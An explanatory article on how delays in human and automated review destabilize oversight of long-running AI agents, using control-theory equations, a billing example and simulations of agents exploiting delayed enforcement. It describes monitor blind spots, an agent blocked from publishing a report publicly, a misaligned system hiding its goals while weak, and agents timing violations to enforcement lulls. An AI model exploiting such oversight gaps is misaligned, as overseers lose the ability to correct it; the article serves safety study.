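# How feedback delay destabilizes oversight of long-running AI agents

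## What an oversight loop is and where its delays come from

In AI oversight, feedback delay is the time from an agent's action until a correction based on that action takes effect. It matters most for long-horizon agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through many actions over hours or days with little human input. By the time a person or automated monitor corrects such an agent, it has taken further actions. Errors accumulate in the meantime, and a correction based on an outdated situation can push the system past its target and back again. Most knowledge of this overshooting comes from older systems such as plumbing, warehouses and factories, and how much of it applies to AI agents is an open question.

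### An agent that works through the night

A language model is a program that produces text, one piece at a time, from the text it receives. A language-model agent is such a model run in a cycle that lets it act. In one set-up of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, as its makers describe it, the model outputs tool calls (such as running a command or opening a file), and the program runs them, adds any messages the user has sent in the meantime, and calls the model again. A task may take anywhere from a handful of rounds to thousands, depending on its length.

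Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, distinguishes three meanings of "long-running" (long chains of reasoning, processes that run for hours or days, and agents that keep an identity and a memory between jobs) and notes that real products blend them. Running time matters most for oversight because it determines how much can happen between human checks. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, describes a typical arrangement at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He asked an agent to rebuild a piece of cosmology software and gave it a written plan, an accuracy target, an established program to test against and a progress file for its lab notes. He then left it to work for a few days and checked in occasionally, sometimes from his phone. He runs agents at night because leaving them idle would mean losing progress. Nuro, which develops self-driving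 vehicles, also runs research agents overnight, and they return finished code changes for review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Suppose a developer goes home and leaves an agent to move a shop's billing records into a new database. At 11 p.m. the agent finds old invoices with no currency marked and fills in US dollars, but some of the invoices were in Canadian dollars. The agent then writes thirty files that depend on this choice, and every test passes. Pan (2026) points out that the person who reviews this work in the morning has an unusual job. The reviewer has to check whether the changed lines are correct, and also find out what the agent decided while nobody was watching and judge whether to agree.

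That review is one turn of an oversight loop, in which an overseer observes an agent, judges how far its behaviour is from what is wanted, and issues a correction that changes later behaviour. The overseer may be a person, a team, an institution or an automated monitor. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also model human oversight as a control loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, after which monitoring resumes on whatever the intervention has changed.

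### Where the hours go

Suppose the wrong currency is entered at 23:00 and the agent's behaviour is not correct again until 11:00 the next day. This twelve-hour delay has several parts that behave differently.

For the first three hours, the mistake leaves no trace that a reader could recognise. Then, at 02:00, the agent writes a table of monthly totals in which the Canadian branch's figures look far too high. Gaube and colleagues say that monitoring gets worse when cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. Tests help only with the cases they cover. For a while, Mishra-Sharma's agent tested its code at only one setting of the physical parameters, so bugs that appeared only at other settings had little chance of being found.

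Someone then has to notice the table, which doesn't happen until 08:40 because the developer is asleep. Even an awake developer could still have missed it. Pan describes review queues that list typo fixes alongside changes to a database's structure, without marking which ones need scrutiny.

The developer decides at 09:30, after asking the accountant which branch the invoices came from. Overseers often wait like this on purpose. *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* (2009), a chapter of *Thinking in Systems* by the systems scientist Donella Meadows, splits delay into perception, response and delivery, using the example of a car dealer who keeps a stock of cars on her lot. The dealer averages five days of sales before she believes demand has risen, and even then makes up only a third of the shortfall with each order. Her caution slows her response but keeps her from chasing every blip. An overseer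 who reacted to each odd line in an agent's log would respond faster but would chase those blips.

The correction now has to reach the agent. According to GitHub's developer documentation, a message sent to a working agent joins a queue and enters the conversation before the next request to the model. Delivery within the current turn is not guaranteed; if the turn ends first, the message waits for the next one. In OpenClaw, too, a new message does not interrupt a tool call that is already running. So if the agent has just started a fifteen-minute test run, the developer's message does not reach it until the run ends at 09:45.

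Last, the agent has to change its behaviour, and reworking the thirty files takes it until 11:00. If the dollar assumption stays in the agent's progress file, the next night's session may well pick it up again. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, add that an agent has delays of its own, from computing an answer, waiting for tools and re-planning.

A faster message channel would have saved this developer at most 15 minutes. Nearly ten of the twelve hours passed before anyone knew something was wrong. This is probably common when agents work at night, though the proportions will differ between settings. Some delay always remains. As Meadows observes, the information in a feedback loop can affect only future behaviour, so no correction could have changed the choice made at eleven o'clock.

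### Fast loops inside slow ones

The developer's review is one loop among several, all of which act on the same agent at different speeds.

The fastest loop checks each action before it runs, so its delay is close to zero. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) examines every tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the session returns to manual approval. In one internal case Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the check stopped the agent from publishing the same report on a public code-sharing site. But a check of this kind would very likely have missed the billing error, because writing "USD"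 into a field destroys nothing and sends nothing anywhere. The harm comes from what the field means, and catching it requires a slower review.

Delays also arise when a company's administrators change the rules for every developer's agent, because the change doesn't reach all the agents at the same time. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, running sessions fetch new rules from the server once an hour, or check every thirty minutes if the company's device-management software delivers them. Some changes don't take effect until the developer accepts a dialog, and a session that has been open for weeks can still lag behind.

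The vendor's control of default settings is an even slower loop. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, because very long waits made the program look frozen. Users soon complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. The company restored the higher setting on 7 April, 34 days after the change. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and the engineers first tried milder remedies, such as notices about how to change the setting.

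Retraining, which changes the model itself, belongs to what Gaube and colleagues call the systemic layer, where developers monitor many cases over days or weeks for patterns that no single case would reveal. In their compliance layer, a hospital's compliance officer might read patient reports and order the developers to retrain a system. Law is slower still. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. Such a rule changes what the faster loops must contain rather than correcting particular actions.

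Terminology for oversight varies, but delay works the same way whichever terms are used. Gaube and colleagues call all of their layers oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for operational measures before or during an action, and use "oversight" for review afterwards and for governance. A third convention is based on the human's role: in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (watching and stepping in) or over the loop (setting goals and reviewing totals). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that over-the-loop review scales well but catches harm to individuals late. It recommends layering the arrangements according to the stakes, with a person approving each decision only above a certain value or where vulnerable people are involved.

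Loops that share an agent can also interfere with each other. Morecroft, Larsen and colleagues (1994), in *To Shower or Not to Shower*, consider two showers that draw on one limited supply of hot water. Each bather, unaware of the other, reacts to a temperature that both of them affect, which makes it much harder to control. Similarly, if a developer tells an agent to be more thorough in the same week that the vendor raises its default effort, each sees the combined result and may attribute it to their own change.

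### The shower that answers late

A shower can illustrate the remaining terms. *The shower equation* (Budd, 2021) describes a bather who finds the water too cold and turns up the hot tap. The hot water takes time to travel through the pipes, so the bather feels no change and turns the tap further. The water then arrives far too hot. The bather turns the tap down hard, again feels no change for a while, and ends up too cold.

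Correction strength, which engineers call gain, is the share of the observed error that the overseer tries to remove per unit of time or per review. A bather who wrenches the tap has a higher correction strength than one who nudges it. A pending correction is one that has been issued but has not yet taken effect, like hot water still on its way through the pipe. Forgetting about pending corrections leads to overcorrection, a correction larger than the error that remains when it takes effect. Oscillation is repeated swinging past the target in alternating directions. Senge notes in *The Fifth Discipline* that the more drastically one turns the knobs, the longer the water takes to reach the right temperature. The critical delay for a given correction strength is the delay beyond which the swings no longer die out. According to Budd's analysis, it is shorter the harder the bather reacts.

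Meadows's car dealer makes the same mistake even though she knows that deliveries take five days. When demand rises, she orders more cars, sees the lot still emptying, and orders more again. Then all the cars arrive. She cuts her orders, but the large earlier ones keep arriving, so she cuts further and runs short.

Something similar can happen with an agent. A user sees it editing the wrong folder and sends a message. Nothing changes because a long tool call is running, so the user sends a second, harsher message. OpenClaw adds the waiting messages to the conversation before the next model call, so the agent may receive both corrections for the same error at once. Similarly, the morning reviewer may find that the agent asked no questions all night and write a rule that it must ask whenever it is in doubt. The next morning, the reviewer finds that the agent has been waiting for an answer since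 10:20 the night before, and relaxes the rule, perhaps too far.

The temperature analogy applies only to some corrections. Like temperature, an agent's caution, verbosity, effort and breadth of permissions can be too high or too low, so corrections to them can overshoot. Fixing the currency on an old invoice is different because once the agent has corrected it, there is nothing left to adjust. Much of what reviewers correct in code is also like this, and the only concern there is that the correction comes late.

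### Damage that accumulates and corrections that destabilize

Delay alone can be harmful. Accumulated damage is the harm done before any correction takes effect, and it depends on how long the delay lasts, how quickly the harm occurs and how much of it can be undone. Fixing thirty files takes a morning. If the agent had also been sending invoices, the shop's customers would have received thousands of wrong bills. Manheim and Homewood list late detection and irreversibility among the ways after-the-fact review fails. A bank that discovers a fraud in time can reverse the payment, but many other actions can't be reversed. Manheim and Homewood also describe a speed mismatch, where harm occurs before a person can understand the situation and react. In that case, the check has to come before the action, because even a better reviewer would be too late.

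The time lost to a delay doesn't depend on how strongly the overseer corrects the agent. Two reviewers who both check at 08:40 have lost the same night, even if one makes much larger corrections. Corrections do cause instability, so their strength matters there. An overseer who never intervened would cause no swings, and one who intervenes gently can often tolerate a delay that would destabilize a more forceful overseer's loop.

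Softer corrections reduce the swings but leave part of the error in place for longer, so the damage keeps growing. Shortening the delay should help with both problems, but making each correction faster does not necessarily shorten the delay. In Meadows's example, the dealer cannot speed up the factory, so she makes up each shortfall in two days instead of three. The swings get much worse because she changes her daily orders more sharply while deliveries take as long as before. The swings shrink when she makes up shortfalls more slowly.

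## Theory: when delayed corrections settle, swing or diverge

Whether delayed corrections steady an agent or make it swing depends mainly on the correction strength multiplied by the delay. The limits for this product come from the study of delay differential equations, which describe systems whose rate of change depends on their own past. The limits are exact for a very simple system, but an AI agent resembles that system only in some respects.

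### One error and one delay

Take a quantity that can be too high or too low, such as an agent's caution, scored in points. Let x be the error in it, positive when the agent is too cautious and negative when it is too bold. The overseer removes a share k of the observed error per hour. An overseer who saw and acted instantly would shrink the error smoothly to zero, however large k was. With a delay of T hours, the correction that takes effect now answers the error of T hours ago:

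dx/dt = −k · x(t − T)

The left side is the rate at which the error changes.

Suppose the delay is twelve hours, as in the billing example, and k is 0.1 per hour. The agent has been 10 points too cautious for some time. Once corrections begin to take effect, they lower its caution by 1 point an hour, and after ten hours the error is gone. But the corrections taking effect at hour ten are still based on the error twelve hours earlier, so the agent's caution keeps falling until hour 22, when the agent is 7 points too bold. The agent then overshoots in the other direction and is 4.6 points too cautious at about hour 48, so the swings are shrinking, but slowly.

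If the overseer pushes 50% harder, raising k to 0.15, the first overshoot is 13 points. That is larger than the original error, and each later swing is wider than the one before.

### Where the limits come from

The standard way to analyse such an equation is to try solutions of the form x = e^(λt), where λ is an unknown number. If λ is real and negative, the error decays smoothly. If λ is a complex number, the error swings, and the swings shrink when the real part of λ is negative and grow when it is positive. Putting this form into the equation gives a condition on λ:

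λ = −k · e^(−λT)

A smooth return corresponds to λ = −s with s positive, which turns the condition into k = s · e^(−sT). The right side is largest when s = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), so no value of s fits if k is larger than that. The error can therefore return without swinging only if kT is at most 1/e, or about 0.368. According to *Oscillation criteria for differential equations with several retarded arguments* (Infante, Koplatadze and Stavroulakis, 2013), Myshkis proved in 1950 that every solution swings when kT exceeds 1/e. His proof also covers strengths and delays that vary over time, provided that the lowest strength multiplied by the shortest delay exceeds 1/e in the long run.

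The second limit separates swings that die out from swings that grow. Exactly on it, the error swings for ever at a constant size, which means that λ = iω, where i is the square root of −1 and ω is the speed of the swing. The condition then splits into two parts:

cos(ωT) = 0 and ω = k · sin(ωT)

The first part gives ωT = π/2, and the second then gives ω = k, so the limit is kT = π/2, or about 1.571. Itkin (2026) derives this limit the same way in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* for a model population under a slow institution, where the swings level off at a finite size.

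At this limit, one full swing lasts four times as long as the delay, so each correction comes a quarter of a swing late. The overseer therefore makes the largest correction just as the error passes through zero.

At k = 0.1 per hour, the error shrinks smoothly to zero for delays up to 3.7 hours. It swings but settles for delays up to 15.7 hours, and beyond that the swings grow. The developer's twelve-hour delay falls in the middle range. Meadows's car dealer waits five days for deliveries. Her kT is about 1.7, just past the limit for settling, when she makes up shortfalls in three days. It rises to 2.5 when she does so in two, which fits the worse swings she then sees. This check is rough because the equation leaves out her averaging of sales.

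In this equation, the error settles fastest in the long run when kT is 1/e, shrinking by about 63 percent in each delay. Stronger corrections bring the error to zero sooner, but it then overshoots and takes longer to settle. With a twelve-hour delay, the strength that settles the error fastest is about 0.03 per hour, less than a third of the strength in the example above. To make the error settle faster than this, an overseer has to shorten the delay.

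### Corrections at regular reviews

Many overseers don't correct continuously. They review an agent every morning, or after every run, and change its instructions then. For them the equation moves in steps:

x(n+1) = x(n) − g · x(n−d)

Here n counts the reviews, g is the share of the observed error that the overseer removes at each one, and d is the age of the data, counted in reviews. Giladi, Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, analysed this equation because it describes the training of neural networks when many computers work in parallel and send in their updates late. They found that the error dies out only if g lies between 0 and

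2 · sin(π / (2(2d + 1)))

As before, substituting x(n) = zⁿ gives z^d · (z − 1) = −g. At the limit, the swing keeps a constant size, so z = e^(iφ), where φ is the angle by which the swing advances from one review to the next. The two sides must have the same size, so g = 2 · sin(φ/2), and the same direction, so φ = π/(2d + 1).

Corrections must be much gentler for the error to shrink without changing sign. With fresh data, each review multiplies the error by 1 − g, so the error never changes sign while g is at most 1. When the data is d reviews old, *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) gives the limit on g as d^d / (d+1)^(d+1).

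| Age of the data in reviews (d) | No swings up to g = | Swings die out below g = | Length of a swing at the limit, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.618 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.105 | 0.445 | 14 |

Oversight loses the most stability when its data goes from fresh to one review old. If a reviewer removes the whole reported error every morning using fresh data, the error is gone after one review. If the data is one review old, an error of 10 becomes 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10, 0 and so on without end.

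Suppose a team wants its agent to ask about 40 questions a day, but the agent has been asking 50 for some time. At each review, the team works from a report that is two reviews old and corrects for 80 percent of the reported error, so g = 0.8.

The first review removes 8 questions, which leaves an error of 2. The second and third reviews still use a report of 10, so each removes another 8, taking the error to −6 and then −14. The fourth review is the first to use a report that shows any improvement. That report gives an error of 2, so the team cuts a little further, to −15.6. Then the reports turn negative and the team starts adding questions back. The errors after the next four reviews are −10.8, 0.4, 12.9 and 21.5. By the thirteenth review the error is −32, and the agent is asking eight questions a day. The next downward swing would take it below zero questions, which is impossible, so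 in practice the agent would stop asking for a while.

With g = 0.3, the same team gets errors of 7, 4, 1, −1.1, −2.3 and −2.6. The error then shrinks, and from the ninth review on it stays within one question of the target. With g = 0.14, just under the limit for a smooth return, the error never overshoots and comes within one question at the tenth review. The stronger correction therefore settles only one review sooner, and it overshoots. If the reports had been fresh, g = 0.8 would have worked very well, with errors of 10, 2 and 0.4.

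For older data, the limit on correction strength is close to π/(2d + 1), so doubling the age of the data roughly halves the safe strength. The formula for continuous correction gives the same limit if half a review interval is added to the delay, because each correction stays in force until the next review. A team that moves from daily to weekly reviews therefore adds about three days of delay, even if every report is up to date when it is reviewed.

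Giladi and colleagues also tested the rule on an image-recognition network, VGG-11, which they first trained for 10,000 passes through its data until it had settled. They then introduced a delay, varied the learning rate (the size of each update) and watched whether the network left its settled state. For each delay, the network left that state when the learning rate exceeded a threshold, and the threshold was inversely proportional to the delay, as the formula predicts. This is good evidence that the rule can hold in a system with millions of interacting parts, at least near a settled state. It is weaker evidence about a person who rewrites an agent's instructions, because a person does not apply the same g every time.

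### Errors that grow or fade by themselves

So far the error has stayed put whenever nobody corrected it. Many errors in an agent's work don't, such as a wrong assumption that spreads from session to session. Let the error grow by itself at rate a:

dx/dt = a · x(t) − k · x(t − T)

Now the overseer can fail by being too gentle. If k is no larger than a, the error never dies out at any delay. If k is larger, there is a critical delay, for which Nishiguchi (2021), in *Stability region and critical delay*, gives an exact formula:

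critical delay = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

When a = 0, this reduces to the earlier limit, π/(2k). For an error that doubles every ten hours, a is 0.069 per hour. A correction strength of 0.2 per hour then works with delays up to 6.5 hours, a strength of 0.1 up to 11.2 hours, and a strength of 0.075 up to 13.7 hours. Weaker corrections allow longer delays, but the strength cannot go below 0.069. As it approaches that value, the critical delay approaches 1/a, or 14.4 hours, beyond which no proportional correction works.

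The reason lies in the condition on λ, which for a swing of constant size now gives k · cos(ωT) = a and k · sin(ωT) = ω. Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives aT = ωT / tan(ωT). For an angle between zero and a quarter turn, the angle divided by its tangent is always less than 1. So once aT reaches 1, there is no border between shrinking and growing swings, and Nishiguchi's result confirms that everything beyond that point is unstable.

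Well before this, error growth narrows the range of workable correction strengths from both ends. With a twelve-hour delay, any strength up to 0.131 per hour works for an error that doesn't grow on its own. If the error doubles every ten hours, the strength has to be between 0.069 and 0.091 per hour. An overseer would need to know the growth rate quite well to stay within that range, and reviewers who judge by feel probably wouldn't know it that well.

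More elaborate correction rules help to a limited extent. A proportional overseer responds only to the size of the error, while an engineer's controller can also use the error's trend and history. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) defines the maximum delay margin as the largest delay up to which a single controller can keep a system stable, whatever the actual delay within that range. If the system is stable by itself, the margin is infinite, because a controller that does nothing leaves it stable at any delay.

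For a self-growing error, the delay margin is finite. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) analyzes a system with one growing mode, at rate p, and one "nonminimum-phase zero" z, a feature that makes the system first respond to a correction by moving the wrong way. The margin for the best linear controller is 2/p − 2/z. With p = 0.1081 and z = 10, this is about 18.3 time units, while the limit for proportional correction of a simple growing error, 1/p, is 9.3. Without the wrong-way response, the margin would be 2/p. The best linear rule therefore at most doubles the delay that proportional correction can tolerate, from 14.4 to 28.9 hours for the error that doubles every ten hours. This limit applies to an overseer who does not know the delay in advance. An overseer who knows it exactly can tolerate longer delays by estimating the agent's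 present state from old observations and pending corrections.

When errors fade by themselves, corrections can arrive much later without destabilizing the loop. Suppose the error fades at rate f and the overseer corrects at k = 0.1 per hour. With f at 0.05 per hour, the critical delay rises from 15.7 to 24.2 hours. When f is at least as large as k, there is no critical delay, because the late corrections are too weak to sustain a swing. If the delay is constant, adding a constant rate of fading never destabilizes a loop that was stable without it, according to *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016).

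Self-recovery, in which an agent repairs its own errors, is a form of fading in this sense. If an agent reruns its tests and fixes what they catch, a slow overseer who gently corrects the remaining errors can do little harm. The same overseer could still cause swings if its corrections were stronger than the agent's own repairs.

*Dynamics of a Mathematical Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Population Model* (2017) applies the same equation to the stem cells that produce blood. Near the healthy state, deviations grow on their own at a rate of 0.021, and the body's delayed correction has a strength of 0.064, with a delay of 2.8 in the model's units of time. Nishiguchi's formula gives a critical delay of about 20 for these rates, which leaves a wide margin. But the rates in the stem-cell model change with the delay, so changing only the delay in the formula doesn't show what a longer delay would do.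 Agents call for the same caution, because one that runs for three days between reviews may compound its errors faster than one that runs overnight.

### What the equation takes for granted

The equation assumes that the overseer can measure the error accurately. If the measurement doubles every error, the overseer corrects twice as hard as intended, and the critical delay halves, from 15.7 to 7.9 hours at an intended strength of 0.1. With a constant bias, the loop can still settle, but at the wrong point. If the test for caution reads 5 points too high, the loop settles with the agent 5 points too bold and the measured error at zero.

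The equation also has a fixed target. When the target moves, a stable loop trails behind it. If the wanted level rises by 1 point an hour and k is 0.1, the agent ends up staying 10 points behind. A larger k would narrow the gap, but with a twelve-hour delay k must stay below 0.131 for the loop to be stable, so the gap cannot shrink below about 7.6 points. A manager who changes the specification every day would see a permanent error of this sort and might well blame the agent.

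Corrections that push in the wrong direction make the error grow whatever the delay, even if there is none, and stronger corrections make it worse. This can happen with language models because an instruction's effect depends on how the model interprets it. For example, a reviewer who adds ten warnings to make an agent more careful could make the instructions so long that the agent overlooks the warning that mattered. The reviewer would then see more careless work and add more warnings.

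The equation assumes a constant delay, whereas a real overseer may answer in ten minutes in the afternoon and in twelve hours at night. Occasional fast answers can keep the error swinging when a constant delay would let it settle. With k = 0.1 per hour and a constant delay of 15 hours, which is inside the limit, the swings die out. Now suppose the overseer observes the error without delay just as it peaks at 10, keeps acting on that observation until it is 15 hours old, and then works from observations that are always 15 hours old. The corrections remove 15 points in the first 15 hours and 5 more in the next ten, which brings the error to −10. If the overseer makes another fresh observation at that moment, and at every later peak and trough, the error keeps swinging between 10 and −10.

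This example sits exactly on the limit for varying delays. Berezansky, Braverman and Domoshnitsky (2026) review the field in *On exponential stability of linear and nonlinear delay differential equations* and give that limit as 3/2 for the strength multiplied by the longest delay, compared with π/2 when the delay is constant. If several corrections act on the same error, each with its own delay, and their strengths vary over time, stability is guaranteed only while the sum of strength times longest delay stays below 1. A developer, an administrator and a vendor who all adjust the same agent are in roughly this position. With a combined strength of 0.1 per hour, the safe delay drops from 15.7 hours, for a single correction with a constant delay, to 10 hours.

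Varying delays reduce the safe correction strength less when reviews are periodic. For data up to two reviews old, a condition that Berezansky and Braverman cite guarantees stability for g below 0.556, compared with 0.618 when the data are always two reviews old. Giladi and colleagues tried random delays drawn from two distributions and found numerically that the safe strength still fell in inverse proportion to the average delay. An overseer can therefore allow for varying delays with a moderate safety margin, but no such margin can compensate for a wrong target or a correction in the wrong direction.

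### Whether alignment is a control problem

These assumptions are central to a dispute about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Some researchers want to treat alignment as a feedback control problem, while others think the comparison fails from the start.

The case for control starts with AI systems that keep learning after release or help build their own successors. If developers could never correct such a system, they would have to give it exactly the right values at the start and hope those values survived every later change. Advocates of control compare this to sending a spacecraft to Mars by choosing the launch angle and never correcting its course. Turbulence during ascent would change the angle slightly, and the craft would miss by millions of kilometres. Real missions succeed because the craft measures its deviation and fires its thrusters. Developers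 might similarly keep a reasonably well-aligned system within acceptable bounds by measuring and correcting it as it changes.

Engineering experience gives this argument some weight. Feedback makes the starting point matter less, and it works even with crude models of the system. The controller can also be far simpler than what it controls, as a thermostat is simpler than the flow of heat through a house. This simplicity matters if people and weaker models are to oversee stronger ones. Advocates say control would require tests that reveal misalignment, ways to change a model that reliably push in the right direction, and a defined target. They count long delays among the main dangers, but point out that developers, unlike rocket engineers, could pause the system between rounds of change.

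*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that alignment research should be more formal, because much of it consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise and come with no guarantees. Perrier proposes sorting methods of control into ten layers, from hardware up to social institutions, and analysing them with optimal control, the mathematics of finding corrections that keep a system near its target with the least effort.

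A worked example joins two of the layers. In one, a controller adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that training sets. In the other, a single noisy score, such as a rating of how toxic the model's answers are, depends on those weights. The controller estimates the weights from the score and computes the best adjustment, a combination that is provably optimal within the example. But the example assumes a numerical target and a known relation between weights and score, and critics say alignment lacks both. Its delay is also at most one step, so the guarantee does not apply to an overseer who sees results the next morning.

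Critics of the control approach hold that control theory suits problems where the engineer knows the target and the distance to it but cannot reach it directly. In alignment, nobody has defined the target precisely or can reliably measure how far a given model is from it. With a reliable measure, they argue, developers could train the model against it and would hardly need control theory. With an imperfect one, strong correction improves the score instead of the behaviour. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

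Some critics add that a system's relevant properties may change abruptly when its ability crosses a threshold, so small, steady corrections would not prepare anyone for the change. Others worry about a system that has the wrong goals from the start and behaves well only while it is weak. Its measured error would be zero during that time, so a feedback loop would have nothing to correct.

Perrier answers several such objections. Perrier argues that complexity does not rule out control, because whole branches of control theory deal with uncertain and only partly observed systems, and even approximate models can yield useful safety bounds. Perrier also says that Goodhart's law threatens every method that optimises anything, and that control theory at least has tools for worst-case conditions. The first answer is reasonable, but Goodhart's law is still a problem for control theory even if other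 methods share it. Worst-case methods generally need a stated limit on the uncertainty, and the critics complain that nobody can say how wrong the measurement might be.

Overseers would still need control theory even if they had a reliable gauge, contrary to what the critics say. The networks that Giladi and colleagues trained had a precisely defined target, and the training method computed the direction of every update. Delay still pushed them out of a settled state when the updates were too large. Someone with a perfect measure of alignment could have the same problem if their corrections were late and too large.

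The objection about target and gauge seems right at present for an AI system's values as a whole, and the delay equation offers little more than a warning there. But day-to-day oversight of agents often deals with narrower things, such as how many questions an agent asks, how much it spends or how many of its actions need approval. A team can set a target for each of these and count the result. The limits above should then hold approximately if the team has measured its own delay and correction strength, which can't be derived from the theorems.

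## Models and simulations of delayed enforcement over many agents

When an institution supervises many agents that gain from breaking its rules, the agents break rules while punishment is rare and stop when it becomes common. If the institution punishes based on old information, violations and punishment can rise and fall in repeated cycles. In simulations, the strength of these cycles depends on the length of the delay, how sharply the institution reacts, and above all how the agents use the enforcement signal.

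### Punishment that follows an old alarm

Itkin models a population in which a share x of the agents breaks the rules at any moment. A rule-breaker gains an amount a over an agent that complies, but pays a cost C if the institution punishes it. The institution sets the probability of punishment, p, from the share of rule-breakers T time units ago:

dx/dt = x(t) · (1 − x(t)) · [a − C · p(x(t − T))]

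The bracket is the average advantage of breaking the rules, and x rises while it is positive. The factor x(1 − x) slows the change when nearly all agents behave alike. The probability of punishment follows an S-shaped curve:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − c)))

Here c is the alarm level at which p is one half, and s is the sharpness of enforcement. The institution tightens enforcement gradually when s is low, but switches from tolerance to crackdown within a narrow band of alarm levels when s is high.

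The population is in balance when p = a/C, because the expected punishment then cancels the gain. Call the share of rule-breakers at that point x*. Without delay, the population returns to x* after any small disturbance. With delay, small deviations from x* obey the simple delay equation for a single error, with a correction strength of

k = s · a · (1 − a/C) · x* · (1 − x*)

The critical delay is therefore π/(2k). In Itkin's numerical case, a is 2, C is 7, s is 10 and c is 0.72. These values give a balance point of about 63 percent rule-breakers, a correction strength of about 3.3, and a critical delay of about 0.47 time units. When Itkin solved the full equation numerically for delays from zero to four times this value, lasting swings began at the delay the formula predicts.

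The correction strength in this model results from the incentives and the enforcement curve, so an institution can raise it without meaning to. Doubling the punishment to 14 shortens the critical delay to about 0.37, while halving the sharpness lengthens it to about 0.88. These effects depend on the form of the model. Itkin cites Iijima (2012) on a related class of models in which delay never destabilizes the mixed population.

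### Why the swings stay bounded

Past the critical delay, swings in the simplified equation for small deviations grow forever, which is impossible for a share of agents. In the full equation, the swings are limited. Dividing both sides by x(1 − x) shows that the log-odds of rule-breaking, ln(x/(1 − x)), change at a rate equal to the bracketed term. Because p lies between 0 and 1, the log-odds can rise no faster than a and fall no faster than C − a.

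When x rises above x*, the institution reacts T time units later, and the log-odds then fall. They can therefore overshoot by at most aT on the way up and, by the same reasoning, by at most (C − a)T on the way down. In Itkin's numerical case with a delay of 0.5, the share of rule-breakers in an oscillating population stays between 12 and 82 percent.

Those are outer limits, and just past the critical delay the swings are much smaller. Near that point the size r of a swing follows, approximately,

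dr/dt = μr − br³

where μ is zero at the critical delay and grows with any further delay. If b is positive, the swing levels off at √(μ/b), which starts from zero. If b were negative, a tiny excess of delay could throw the population straight into large swings. Itkin proves that b is positive for every enforcement curve of this shape that has a balance point, and also checked the sign numerically on a grid of 54,000 parameter combinations. Mathematicians call this a supercritical Hopf bifurcation. The proof covers only delays slightly beyond the limit. At one and a half times the critical delay, sharper enforcement produced larger swings, some of them reaching close to the point where all or none of the population breaks the rules.

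### Simulating 240 agents

The equation treats the population as a single well-mixed group, so Itkin also simulated 240 separate agents in a network of six communities. At each step, an agent acts loyally, moderately or radically. More radical actions bring larger rewards, especially when an agent's neighbours are active too, but the punishment for them is also heavier. The alarm is the average activity of the population, weighted by how visible each agent is. The chance of punishment depends on the alarm level a fixed number of steps earlier.

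Itkin compared three kinds of agent. Fixed-policy agents act radically in 8 percent of steps, whatever happens. Reactive agents have no memory between steps and apply a threshold rule to the old alarm, their neighbours' activity and any punishment they have just received from the institution. Learning agents use Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a table of estimated long-run rewards for each action in each situation and updates it after every step.

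For each combination of agent and delay, Itkin ran 50 simulations of 500 steps with different random seeds. A run counts as "runaway" if the share of radical agents exceeds 40 percent at any time in its second half. In these runs, the share swung widely and reached high peaks, but its average over that half never exceeded 30 percent, so "runaway" does not mean a sustained takeover.

| Delay in steps | Runaway, fixed-policy agents | Runaway, reactive agents | Runaway, learning agents |
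|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The reactive agents show the effect of delay most clearly because every run with them was stable when the alarm was current. In a finer series of delays, 90 percent of runs were stable with a delay of two steps, but 62 percent ran away with a delay of three. When the alarm drops, all these agents become radical at once, and by the time the punishment arrives, the alarm has risen sharply again.

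The zeros for fixed-policy agents follow from the design. These agents ignore the alarm, so there is no feedback loop to destabilize. Each of the 240 agents acts radically 8 percent of the time, so 40 percent of them will practically never do so at once.

Itkin attributes the learning agents' partial resilience to memory, because their tables retain the effects of past punishments and keep them from exploiting every lull in enforcement. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The learning agents also explore at random in 8 percent of steps, and Itkin says such randomness damps swings. They were also less stable than the reactive agents without any delay, when only about 42 percent of their runs were stable. An experiment that gave reactive agents the same randomness, or learning agents none, would help separate the effects of memory and randomness.

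The ranking of the three kinds of agent held for runaway thresholds from 30 to 50 percent, although the runaway rate for reactive agents at a delay of 20 ranged from 100 percent down to 64 percent. The ranking also held in a denser network, where 77 percent of runs with learning agents ran away at that delay. The order therefore seems robust within the simulation, but the exact percentages mean little outside it.

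Each learning agent in the simulation is a table of 108 numbers, one for each of three actions in 36 situations. None of the simulated agents is a language model, which might read the rules, work out that enforcement lags behind, or coordinate with other agents. It is hard to say whether this would reduce the swings or make them worse. With language models, the swings may also depend on agents adjusting their behaviour to the current level of enforcement. Coding agents that never learn how strict current reviews are may resemble the fixed-policy agents, at least until someone rewrites their instructions or retrains them on the results of those reviews.

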